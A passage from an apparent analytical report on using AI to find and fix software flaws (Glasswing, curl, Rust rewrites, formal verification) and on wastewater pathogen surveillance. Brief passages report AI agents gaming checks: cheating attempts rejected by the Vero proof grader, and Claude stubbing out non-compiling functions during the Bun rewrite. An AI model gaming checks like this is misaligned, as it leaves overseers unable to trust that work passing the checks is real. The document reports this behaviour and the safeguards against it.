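Patrick Garrity, who wrote the September analysis, works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and so has a commercial interest in how people judge a rival source. But his figures come mostly from Anthropic's own records, and anyone can check them. In November VulnCheck described the project's 217 fixes as "a staggering failure". The ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings.

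The ledger probably undercounts the fixes. In September, Garrity noticed that the dashboard showed 421 patches when the ledger showed 202, and he suspected careless record-keeping. Anthropic withholds the details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends, which may account for some of the difference. In its own tracking, VulnCheck also attributed 442 CVEs to Anthropic, more than twice the 217 fixes in the ledger. A CVE can exist before there is a patch, so maintainers may not have fixed all 442 flaws.

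VulnCheck also questioned how Anthropic could claim that 94.2 per cent of the findings it had checked were real while marking so many as duplicates or withdrawing them. Part of the answer is that the percentage includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). For example, if two researchers report the same missing check in the image library, both reports are accurate, but the second doesn't help the maintainer. The 94.2 per cent therefore measures how often the AI's findings were real, and overstates how often they were useful to maintainers.

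The criticism of the AI's ratings is harder to answer. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. Maintainers use ratings to decide what to fix first, so if nearly every flaw is marked urgent, they have to redo the third step themselves.

VulnCheck pointed out that attackers were known to have used only two of the 442 CVEs. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or the project may have reached them first. We can't tell which from the number of known attacks.

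Anthropic's main explanation for the gap between findings and fixes is that people have to check what the AI finds. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that by 8 October the company had more than 29,000 candidate flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything at once.

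The wait wastes some of the work. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in the ledger before Anthropic told them. In another case, according to VulnCheck, the security company Aisle had found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report arrived. OpenSSL's users were no worse off, but the people who checked Anthropic's finding could have spent that time on something else.

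### How long the backlog would take

On 2 November Anthropic's dashboard counted 37,966 candidate findings, and its ledger marked 217 as fixed, which leaves 37,749. In the 55 days since VulnCheck's September count, the ledger had gained 15 fixes. At that rate, the backlog would take

*37,749 ÷ 15 × 55 days ≈ 138,000 days*

or about 380 years. This is a bad forecast, because small changes in what we count produce completely different answers. The dashboard gained 208 patches in the same period, and using its figures reduces the answer to about 27 years. But most of the 37,966 candidates were unconfirmed, and maintainers can't patch a flaw that nobody has told them about. They had received 5,087 reports and patched 629, which leaves 4,458. At the dashboard's rate, those would take a little over three years.

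The backlog would take three years to clear only if no more reports arrived. During those 55 days, Anthropic added 57 new candidates to the dashboard for every patch, so at these rates the backlog would never disappear. But maintainers had received many of the reports only recently, so patches for them may still come. The calculation also treats all flaws as equally important. If the maintainers of the image library fixed the five flaws that let an attacker take over a scanner and left fifty that only blur the picture, they would remove most of the danger but less than a tenth of the backlog.

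The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched rose from about 6 per cent in May to 12 per cent in November, even though the number of reports had more than tripled. Maintainers patched roughly three or four of these flaws a day in both the summer and the autumn, while the AI's discoveries sped up, as we would expect if people, and not the AI, were now limiting the rate of repair.

### OSS Scanner and curl

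Anthropic responded by letting maintainers get findings without waiting for human review. Its OSS Scanner, launched in October, uses its strongest models to scan open-source projects for free and sends the results straight to the maintainers. These unreviewed reports don't start the usual 90-day countdown to publication. In an early trial, professional testers assessed 97 findings that the scanner had rated high or critical. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known problems, and one was invalid.

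This gets information to maintainers faster because they do the checking themselves. Anthropic says the service is for teams that can already keep up with confirmed serious flaws. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation was happy with this tradeoff. He told Help Net Security that the reports his team received from Anthropic, including unedited AI output, were as good as reports from people and sometimes better, especially when they came with a working exploit that an engineer could try immediately.

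The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, had a more mixed experience. They joined in late October, and on 5 November the scanner sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) by Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project. VulnCheck cited an early count, in which the maintainers had rejected 19 of the first 34 reports, as further evidence against Anthropic's accuracy figures.

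Stenberg later gave the results for all 45. Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, which might make curl misbehave but wouldn't help an attacker. Three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The AI had therefore found a real fault in 41 of the 45 cases, but was right to call it a vulnerability in only five.

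That is a failure at the third step more than at the first. Stenberg thought the reports were high in quality but classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. He added that curl had recently become stricter about this, so some of the 36 might have passed a year earlier. The trial of 97 findings gave a much better result partly because it included only those rated high or critical, whereas the scanner had rated 44 of the 45 curl findings low. The curl maintainers were also judging their own program and knew which strange combinations of settings nobody would ever use.

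The scanner had already proved more valuable to curl than those 45 reports suggest. Earlier in the autumn, a researcher at Anthropic had used it to find one of the worst curl flaws in a long time, which could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run commands on a user's computer. Stenberg and his colleagues brought their next release forward by a few weeks and shipped it on 14 October with fixes for that flaw and 21 others. One find like that may well be worth dozens of trivial reports, if the maintainers aren't too busy with those to notice it.

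The quality of incoming reports has risen within a year. In March, volunteers were complaining about vague and mistaken reports from AI agents, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Within weeks, Stenberg said that the bad reports to curl had stopped and that good ones were arriving too fast to handle. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reports that the maintainers of several other projects agreed with him. Maintainers can discard a bad report once they recognise it, but each good one requires several more steps.

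Curl has coped better than most projects could. Within two weeks of the email, its maintainers had assessed all 45 reports and dealt with all but eleven of the bugs. But its team is experienced, and some of them earn a living from the project. Since late October, they have also asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly so that outsiders can help assess and fix them, though this also reveals the flaws to attackers sooner.

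Those who find flaws can also help fix them. Aisle's engineers, using AI, have found 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities, more than anyone else. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) says that they have also contributed several dozen changes to the code, and he praises the arrangement without reservation. A maintainer who receives a fix along with each report still has to check it, but that usually takes less time than writing one.

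### Owners who repair their own code

Patching takes fewer steps when whoever finds the flaw also owns the program. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that it took two weeks to find 22 flaws in Firefox with Opus 4.6, and that Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity.

Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws from the later search with Mythos Preview in a single version, Firefox 150, while open-source maintainers had patched about an eighth of the flaws in Anthropic's reports by November. Mozilla employs engineers who know the code, and it doesn't need to be persuaded that Firefox matters. It chooses its own release dates, and most copies of the browser update themselves. Mozilla can therefore almost skip the fourth step, and the eighth takes days for most users.

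Companies that scanned their own software with Claude Security, a product Anthropic sells to businesses, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks. That is about 100 a day, compared with three or four a day in the open-source programme. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to the companies fixing their own code, since open-source repairs usually have to go through volunteers and private disclosure.

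The comparison is rough because Anthropic has a product to sell and doesn't say how many companies took part or how serious the 2,100 flaws were. A hundred companies each fixing one easy flaw a day would produce the same total. Still, the companies reached this speed with people in the process. The product drafts a patch and puts it in a separate copy of the code, and Anthropic promises in *Claude Security* that nothing ships without the customer's approval. Human approval seems to slow patching much less when the person approving knows the code and has working hours set aside for the review.

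Google and OpenAI have also moved from finding flaws towards fixing them. Since 2016, Google's OSS-Fuzz has tested open-source programs by feeding them huge numbers of malformed inputs to see what breaks. It reports the flaws it finds but leaves maintainers to write the fixes. In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an AI agent that also writes the fix. Over the previous six months it had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, and researchers had reviewed each one before submitting it. That is far fewer than the thousands of flaws in Anthropic's ledger, but these were finished fixes that maintainers could accept.

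OpenAI's Codex Security searches a program for flaws, tries to confirm them in an isolated copy and proposes patches. Curl has used it alongside tools from Aisle and Zeropath. Together the tools led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, according to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026), a Japanese trade report. There is no separate figure for OpenAI's share. The report also says Stenberg finds AI-written patches useful but often incomplete, so a developer still has to check and adjust them.

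More organisations may soon be in Mozilla's position. In June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more, including some in water, power and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that many partners now use the model to write patches, and that Anthropic wants to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed. If the firm that makes the water company's pumps took part, it could find and fix flaws in its own controller program, which volunteers and outside researchers have probably never seen.

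### Fixes that never reach the released version

A maintainer can fix a flaw and still leave users exposed. Most projects have a main copy of the code, where developers work, and one or more released versions, which everyone else runs. Suppose the image library's developers are working on version 6 while hospitals run version 5. If someone adds the missing length check to the main copy, version 6 will include the fix when it comes out, but version 5 will stay vulnerable until someone copies the fix into it too, which programmers call backporting.

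Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, searched for security fixes that had not been copied to older versions that are still supported. He told Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, that the search produced thousands of results, including serious flaws in popular projects. In most cases the maintainers knew they were fixing a vulnerability, and they had often noted its number beside the change. Only the maintainers know which old versions they still support, so the copying is largely manual, and small teams tend to neglect the automation that would help.

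These results come from one security company and haven't been independently checked, but AI seems well suited to the problem. Checking whether version 5 contains a known fix is a much narrower task than searching for an unknown flaw. An AI could compare the two versions every night and draft the missing change. Some of the patches in Glasswing's totals may have the same gap, because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched upstream once a fix has landed with the maintainers. Anthropic warns that this doesn't mean people have installed it.

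### Installation

Installing fixes is an enormous task for widely used software. *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) repeats an estimate that there may be thirty billion copies of curl. Many are inside other products, whose owners don't know they have curl. When curl released its 22 fixes on 14 October, each of those products still needed its own update.

Delay at this stage causes much of the harm. Anthropic notes that a large fraction of real-world damage comes from flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices. Infosecurity magazine reported in October that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to the credit-rating firm Moody's. Patching takes this long even though attackers are already using these flaws and organisations have every reason to hurry. Three months is half of a six-month lead over attackers, not counting the time maintainers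 need to produce the fix.

Organisations often have good reasons to wait before installing an update. A faulty one could stop every scanner in the hospital, so the technicians try it on one machine first, and they can't take the others out of use while patients are waiting. AI could help by predicting which updates will cause trouble, or by running the trial on a simulated scanner. But there is much less evidence that AI shortens this step than that it finds flaws, and none of the totals from Glasswing, Claude Security or DARPA's contest measures it. Premise 4 is therefore well supported for programs like Firefox that update themselves, but weakly supported for most equipment.

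Some equipment can't be updated. The water company's controller is twenty years old, and its manufacturer may have closed or lost the original code. Other devices store their software in memory that can't be rewritten, or would need a new safety certificate after any change. An AI could find many flaws in such a controller without making any of them possible to repair.

The company can still make the flaws harder to reach. If the AI reports that an over-long message crashes the controller, engineers can install a small filter in front of the controller to discard long messages. They can also remove the controller's connection to the internet and require a second proof of identity from anyone who logs in from outside. Anthropic recommends such measures because they don't depend on any single patch arriving in time, and they work against flaws nobody has found yet. But a contractor's infected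 laptop, plugged in behind the filter, could still send the long message. The only complete repair is a new controller, which might take the company years to buy and install. The new controller's software will also have flaws unless its makers write it differently.

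## Proving code correct and rewriting it in safer languages

If the makers of a new pump controller write its software in a programming language that checks every length automatically, they prevent all the flaws that missing length checks would cause, including in code added later, without anyone having to find them. Searching for flaws and repairing them one at a time removes only the ones somebody has found. If the program lacks sixty length checks and an AI finds fifty of the gaps, an attacker can still look for the other ten.

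Removing a whole class of flaws makes premise 3 easier to satisfy, because people can eliminate every flaw in the class without knowing how many there were. Rewriting code in a safer language does this for memory-handling mistakes. Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, can rule out many more kinds of mistake, but it has always cost far more.

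### A proof in miniature

Suppose the controller has a function called *limit*. It takes the pressure an engineer asks for, in bars, and decides what to send to the pump, where anything above 10 could burst a pipe:

*limit(x) = 10 if x is greater than 10, and x otherwise*

The specification is a precise statement of what the function must do, such as "for every number x, limit(x) is at most 10". Engineers could test a thousand pressures and still miss one that fails, but a proof covers every pressure. If x is greater than 10, the function returns 10. Otherwise, it returns x, which is at most 10. Both results meet the specification. The proof checker is a program that confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic and that no case is missing.

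Suppose someone changes the function so that it always returns 0. The proof checker will still accept a proof that the function meets the specification, because 0 is at most 10, but the town will have no water. A stronger specification would also require limit(x) to equal x whenever x is 10 or less. That rules out the useless version, but it also requires the function to pass on a request for a pressure of −3, because the specification's author didn't consider negative numbers.

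### Accepting a proof from an untrusted AI

Finding a proof can take a long search, but checking one is mechanical, much as anyone can check a finished sudoku that took an expert an hour to solve. The core of a proof checker can be small enough for specialists to study line by line, so people have to trust that core but not the author of the proof. An AI that wants to sabotage the controller can refuse to supply a proof, but it can't make a sound checker accept a false one.

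They still have to look at what the AI proved and what it assumed. An AI could weaken the specification or add an axiom, which is a statement that the checker accepts without proof. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI-written proofs, guards against both. Its grading program copies only the parts that the AI is allowed to write into a fresh version of the project, and rejects any proof that relies on an unapproved axiom. Another AI helps look for subtler tricks. The precautions were necessary, since 14 per cent of the best system's failures were attempts that the grader rejected as cheating.

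### What seL4 cost

The best-known verified program is seL4, a small kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs can reach. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The group verified 7,500 lines of the C with 200,000 lines of proof, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. Everything from design to verification took about 25 person-years. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper on a newer operating system built on seL4, attributes about 12 of those person-years to engineering that wouldn't need repeating and puts the cost at $350 per line.

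Changing verified software also takes a lot of work. When the team added one feature to seL4, proving the kernel correct again took about another person-year, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026).

The effort of proving code correct grows roughly with the square of the specification's length. A 100-page specification takes 100² = 10,000 units of work, but ten separate 10-page specifications take 10 × 10² = 1,000. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* therefore recommends building systems from small modules that people can verify independently. This works only if the modules interact little, because otherwise someone also has to prove that they work together correctly.

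Proofs are expensive, but there is some evidence that they make software more reliable. The seL4 project's website cites a study of compilers, which turn source code into programs a computer can run. The researchers spent about six years of computer time trying to make CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, produce wrong code. As of early 2011 they had failed, though they had succeeded with every other compiler they tested.

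### How much of the proof AI can write

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) coined the term "vericoding" for using AI to write verified programs from a specification, and predicted that AI would soon make such programs far cheaper to produce. It compared this with mathematics, where AI's success rate on one collection of theorems had risen from 21 per cent to more than 82 per cent in a few years.

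A year later, Vero tested AI agents on 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications in all. Thirty of the projects came from ordinary Python libraries, and the rest from software that people had already verified in other proof languages. The agents had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove that it met every specification.

An agent got no credit for a project unless it proved everything. One example specification, for a bank, requires a new account to have a balance of zero. A program that erased every other account whenever it opened a new one would satisfy that requirement, so the other specifications have to rule it out.

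GPT-5.5, set to reason for as long as possible, completed 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight and Claude Sonnet 5 two. GPT-5.5 proved 87 per cent of the individual specifications, but it often failed on those about a whole project, which first required a chain of intermediate results. Ten projects were not completed by any system. The Claude models were still writing proofs when time ran out, so a longer limit might have helped them. Stronger models have appeared since.

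Each of the 27 projects took 90 minutes, compared with 12 person-years for seL4, but the programs were far smaller. GPT-5.5 typically wrote about 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof, so like seL4, its programs needed many lines of proof for each line of code. In five cases, an agent made its task easier by replacing a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications. A water company might accept a slower controller that was proven correct, but a company that handles millions of payments might not.

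AI should keep getting better at writing proofs quickly, because a proof checker can score its attempts automatically. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trained a model on the checker's results, which a separate audit for cheating could override. The model's success rate rose from 66.1 to 93.5 per cent on DafnyBench, a collection of small verification problems, and from 56.3 to 100 per cent on tasks from SWE-Proof, which come from real software projects.

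### Who writes the specification

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real requests for software changes, each with a known correct answer. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to make the changes. About a quarter of its patches that passed every hidden test were still wrong for some input. When they gave the model the correct specification, its success rate rose from 85 to 95 per cent.

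Opus gained nothing when it had to write the specification itself. Ma and colleagues report that only 56 per cent of its specifications passed their audit, though their separate failure rates for solved and unsolved requests imply a figure nearer 43 per cent. The faulty specifications usually covered only part of the required behaviour, like the one that allowed *limit* to return 0 every time.

No proof checker can fix this, because, as Saxe argued, no specification fully captures what people want. AI can still help by looking for absurd programs that satisfy a specification and showing them to an engineer. She would see at once that a pump that never runs is wrong, even if she couldn't have written the specification. But someone who understands the pumps has to judge these programs, and premise 5 requires that person to have the time and the authority.

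### Memory safety and TRACTOR

Memory safety is a narrower guarantee that needs no specification from the programmer. In the earlier example of an over-long name that spills into neighbouring memory, a C program will usually keep writing unless its author remembered to check the length. Rust, a newer language, checks the length automatically and stops the program if the name doesn't fit. Its compiler also rejects programs that might use memory after giving it back. Programmers can switch off some of these protections in sections marked "unsafe", where they have to avoid the mistakes themselves.

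*The Great Refactor*, by Bradley and Sastry, cites an estimate that memory errors cause about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities in software written in C and C++. It also notes that memory errors fell from 76 to 24 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities over six years. Rewriting old C code in Rust could therefore remove most of its vulnerabilities, but until recently experts needed several years to rewrite even a medium-sized program.

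DARPA, the American defence research agency behind the AI Cyber Challenge, wants to automate this work. Its *TRACTOR* programme (Translating All C to Rust) aims to produce code as good as a skilled Rust developer would write. MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the results, and by September 2026 it had released two sets of test programs and three larger projects. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026) describes them.

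Intel, one of the participants, tried its translator on 80 of the test programs, each 150 to 3,000 lines long. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) reports that 63 to 75 of the translations passed all their tests, depending on the AI model and on whether it could see test results as it worked. The number of tests per program varied greatly, and some programs had only one.

Intel also translated about 112,000 lines of libgit2, software that tracks changes to files, without using its tests. The translation, about 116,000 lines of Rust with no unsafe sections, compiled and was memory-safe, but several functions were missing and some commands crashed immediately. A developer working with an AI got one important command running correctly in eight hours, for about $6.50 in AI fees. Arvinte and Cornelius confirmed an exact match with the original only for that command, on one collection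 of files.

The weak point is how people check translations. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) re-examined the published output of eleven AI translators by comparing how the original and translated programs behaved on the same inputs. It found 160 defects, with faulty translations from all eleven. One translated program printed the last three lines of a file when asked for the last three bytes. The count is probably too low, because the method missed many of the errors that Hassnain planted to test it.

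The translators' own checks had approved 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 of those cases, the check had never compared the two programs on an input that revealed the fault. One translator used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible input up to some limit. It approved 21 faulty translations because a setup mistake kept the comparison from running. Proof checkers have the same weakness, since an engineer who sees only "passed" can't tell what was compared.

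### The Great Refactor

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published Bradley and Sastry's proposal to translate important open-source libraries on a much larger scale. A new non-profit would rewrite 100 million lines in Rust before 2030, at a cost of about $100 million. It would begin with widely used libraries that have few maintainers but enough tests to check a translation. Rust and security experts on its staff would review the translations, and other staff would help maintainers adopt them.

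Bradley and Sastry estimate that this would save $2 billion. They assume that attackers exploit 0.5 per cent of vulnerabilities, that each exploited vulnerability costs $4.8 million on average, and that fixing any vulnerability costs $3,000. The expected cost per vulnerability is then $27,000, made up of $24,000 from attacks and $3,000 for the fix. If 70 per cent of vulnerabilities are memory errors, savings of $2 billion imply about 100,000 vulnerabilities in the 100 million lines, or one per thousand lines.

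That is about thirty times the rate that Ozment and Schechter reported for new code in OpenBSD. At OpenBSD's rate, the savings would be only about $60 million, less than the project would cost. Neglected libraries may well have far more flaws than OpenBSD, but nobody knows their actual rate, and the $2 billion estimate depends heavily on it.

Rewriting code at $1 per line is far cheaper than seL4's $350, but it comes with much weaker guarantees. A library rewritten in Rust could still let anyone log in with an empty password, because Rust's checks don't cover this kind of mistake. Bradley and Sastry also expect attackers to turn to other methods, such as tricking employees, and they list slow installation among the plan's limits.

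### Bun in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to move Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, from Zig to Rust. Zig leaves memory management to the programmer, much as C does. About 64 copies of Claude worked at once and converted 535,496 lines in eleven days. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he isn't a neutral source, but Willison (2026), an independent programmer, confirmed in July that the Rust version was running inside Anthropic's Claude Code product.

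The AI usage would have cost about $165,000 at normal prices, or 31 cents per line. At that rate, 100 million lines would cost $31 million, compared with the $5 million the Great Refactor budgets for AI. Intel's translation of libgit2 cost about 2 cents per line, but with far less checking.

Sumner had several ways to catch mistakes. Bun's existing tests made more than a million checks and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. The new version had to pass all of them on six combinations of processor and operating system, with none skipped or deleted. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and Sumner read much of the code himself. This supervision mattered, because at one stage Claude was replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins until he changed its instructions.

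But nobody proved that the rewrite behaves like the original, and no person read every line of the change, which added about a million lines. The AI reviewers used the same model that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same kinds of errors. Users and developers have found 19 bugs that the rewrite introduced, all of which have been fixed. One arose because Rust leaves certain debugging checks out of the finished program, and one of those checks contained code the program needed.

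Memory safety limited the damage from another bug. The old version had a bug that could make it write just past the end of a list. The rewrite copied the bug and, by lowering a limit, made it much easier to trigger. Rust stopped the program before it could overwrite other memory, so the result was a crash rather than a possible security hole.

Bun isn't fully memory-safe. About 4 per cent of its Rust code is in unsafe sections, and it still depends on large C and C++ components, including the engine that runs the JavaScript. Attackers might concentrate on those parts.

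Not every system can be rewritten as quickly as Bun was. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* responds to a Microsoft job advertisement with the slogan "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". It praises the ambition but calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers could modernize such large systems in months. The Bun rewrite beat Microsoft's target, at about 1.5 million lines a month, but it had a million checks and an engineer who had written the original, and a rewrite of the water company's controller may have neither.

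AI could supply some of the missing tests by recording how the old program responds to many inputs. Intel used Claude Mythos Preview to write tests for 68 small libraries, at an average cost of about $13 per library. The tests ran an average of 88 per cent of the branches in the code, which are the alternative paths a program can take. When Intel used the tests to guide its translator, the results were as good as with tests written by experts. Such tests record the old program's mistakes as expected behaviour, so they can show that a translation is faithful but not that the original was right.

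### What lies outside the proof

Even a perfect proof with a perfect specification applies only to a mathematical model of a computer. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues extended the seL4 proof from the C source down to the code the processor runs, so a faulty compiler can't undermine it. But the hardware still has to behave as the model assumes. If a faulty memory chip changes a 0 to a 1, the proof no longer describes what the machine is doing.

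An attacker may also learn secrets from a side channel, which is information the computer leaks through physical behaviour such as timing or power use. Suppose a program compares a password one letter at a time and stops at the first wrong letter. It always gives the correct answer, so it meets the obvious specification. But a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to reject, so an attacker can work out the password letter by letter. Engineers can add timing to the specification, but this covers only the leaks they think of and works only if the hardware's timing is predictable.

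Most systems also contain far more unverified code than verified code. The seL4 proof left out the 1,200 lines of start-up code and 600 lines of assembly. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) notes that complex parts such as memory management lie outside the kernel. Each proof in SWE-Proof covers only the changed code and relies on tested but unproven assumptions about the functions that code calls.

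A verified core can still limit the damage, because Klein and colleagues also proved that seL4 enforces its rules about which programs may reach which others. The water company could run its remote-login software in one compartment and the pump controls in another. A criminal who broke into the login software could then reach the pump controls only through connections the company had allowed. This protection works even if nobody fixes the login software, but it is useless if the company allows a connection that can set any pressure.

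### Whether defence wins in the end

Buterin claimed in his reply to *AI 2027* that the end state of cybersecurity favours defence. Proofs and safe languages are the best reason to believe him. A better AI helps an attacker search for flaws, but it can't find a memory error in a program that has none. If defenders could remove every flaw from important software, greater intelligence would give an attacker no further advantage against the code itself.

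The most serious expert objection to his claim dates from 1979, when the computer scientists DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis wrote that "the discontinuous nature of programming sounds the death knell for verification." *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* quotes them to explain why formal methods have had so little practical effect. A small change to a program can require a large change to its proof, as with the feature that took the seL4 team a person-year. Since most software changes every week, its proof would always be out of date, and the end state would never be reached.

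AI weakens this objection considerably, because it could redo a proof overnight for a few dollars. However, nobody has yet shown that it can do this for a large program that keeps changing, and Ye and colleagues leave testing the maintenance of verified code to future work. Each new feature also needs a new specification, and writing specifications is what AI currently does worst. Buterin's claim is therefore most convincing for components that change slowly and have a clear purpose, such as kernels, encryption libraries and programs that read image files. It is much less convincing for a hospital's whole network, where staff add equipment every month and few people could specify exactly who should have access to what.

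## Early detection of pathogens and physical barriers to infection

Mozilla can patch most copies of its browser within days, but nobody can update human immune systems that quickly. Until a new disease has a vaccine or drug, defenders can limit it mainly by detecting it early and making it harder to transmit. AI already helps with detection, while reducing transmission depends mostly on fans, filters and germicidal lamps.

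### Tests that don't need a target

Biosurveillance means routinely testing people, wastewater or air to notice outbreaks early. Most programmes use PCR, which copies one chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure. In *Metagenomics*, SecureBio, a biosecurity research group whose detection team was formerly the Nucleic Acid Observatory, compares PCR to the search command in a word processor, which finds only the word that somebody typed in. That makes PCR quick and cheap for known viruses such as measles or polio, but nobody can specify the sequence of a virus that has never been seen.

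Metagenomic sequencing instead reads all the genetic material in a sample. The laboratory breaks the DNA and RNA into short fragments and reads each one, and software compares the results with databases of known organisms. A new influenza virus would leave fragments that partly match known influenza. A less familiar virus might leave fragments that match nothing in the databases, but finding the same fragments in more cities each week would still be a warning.

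Fragments that join pieces from two sources not found together in nature suggest genetic engineering. SecureBio looks for these too, and *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* reports that it found an engineered cytomegalovirus in wastewater. The virus was harmless and came from vaccine research at one of the monitored sites.

*U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026) notes that the method is more expensive than PCR and usually takes at least several days. It can also pick up people's own genes, which raises privacy concerns. Detecting a new virus in wastewater is especially difficult because most of the genetic material comes from bacteria, human cells and other organisms, so the virus may account for only a few fragments in a billion.

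### What AI adds

SecureBio plans to sequence 80 billion read pairs a week, where a read pair is the sequence from the two ends of one fragment. If software flagged one in every 100 million as suspicious, experts would have 800 flags to examine each week. SecureBio's reviewers were already nearly overwhelmed when the group began giving the flags to leading AI models, along with written criteria and a tool for searching known sequences. The models settle the clear-cut cases, which has cut the human workload by about 80 per cent, according to SecureBio. A cut of that size would leave experts with 160 of the 800 flags, but it doesn't measure how often the AI dismisses something that matters.

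AI might also help with fragments that resemble nothing in the databases. In a hypothetical example from the Institute for Progress (IFP), one model flags a few hundred odd sequences from aircraft wastewater, and a second predicts the shape of the protein each would produce. An AI agent then finds that one of these proteins looks like hemagglutinin, which influenza viruses use to infect cells, and alerts a human. IFP acknowledges that it's hard to predict which uses of AI will prove most valuable. A protein's shape is also only a clue, since many proteins that look alike behave differently.

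### How many days a better test gains

Suppose infections double every three days. One system notices the disease when 1 per cent of people have it, and a better one notices at 0.1 per cent. The warning arrives earlier by

*days gained = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ 0.1) = 3 × 3.3 ≈ 10*

Another tenfold improvement, to 0.01 per cent, gains ten more days but may need ten times as much sequencing. *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* describes how SecureBio estimates what fraction of fragments come from a virus when 1 per cent of people are infected, then works out how much sequencing earlier detection would take. If the fraction were one in 10 million, a billion read pairs would contain about 100 from the virus with 1 per cent of people infected, 10 at 0.1 per cent and one at 0.01 per cent.

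The number of infections also keeps growing while the sample is in transit or waiting to be tested. The table shows what share of people would be infected by the time officials heard the result, again assuming that infections double every three days.

| Infected when the sample is taken | 14 days to a result | 7 days | 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
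| 0.01% | 0.25% | 0.05% | 0.02% |

The 25 per cent figure is too high, because growth slows as people become immune. Cutting the wait from fourteen days to three helps slightly more than a tenfold gain in sensitivity, and needs no extra sequencing. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave SecureBio $17.2 million, partly to make that cut. Most of the improvement will come from moving samples faster, automating laboratory work and reorganising the computing, so better AI models will contribute only a little.

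Early detection by sequencing is most useful against diseases that spread quietly. In *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens*, Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues (2026) simulated three detection systems in a military population, which started from people's symptoms, wearable sensors or continuous environmental sampling. Environmental sampling improved detection the most for a virus like the original Covid strain. Its advantage shrank when the disease spread very easily, when few infections were asymptomatic, or when the disease developed quickly. This supports Buterin's doubt that the quiet-spreading weapons in *AI 2027* could reach everyone without setting off alarms, provided that enough places had the equipment.

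### Programmes running in 2026

Very few places have untargeted wastewater sequencing. The largest public collection of this data comes from CASPER, a coalition of SecureBio and several American laboratories. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples from 27 sites in nine states. The sewers at these sites serve 13 million people, about 4 per cent of the US population.

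CASPER once found measles in a sewer system serving over a million people when there was a single known case, and by March 2026 it had detected measles 21 times. SecureBio points out that nobody has counted the cases it missed, so the single-case detection doesn't establish a detection threshold of one in a million. CASPER's fastest warning by then had reached a health department seven days after the sample was taken.

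The United States has far more sites that look for known diseases. Adalja and colleagues report that from 2020 to 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) spent about $360 million a year on genetic surveillance. This paid for testing at airports and at 1,500 sites covering about 45 per cent of the population. The budget fell to $155 million in 2026, and the president requested $70 million for 2027. Several medical societies asked Congress for at least $120 million for the national wastewater system alone, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC wastewater surveillance funding drying up*.

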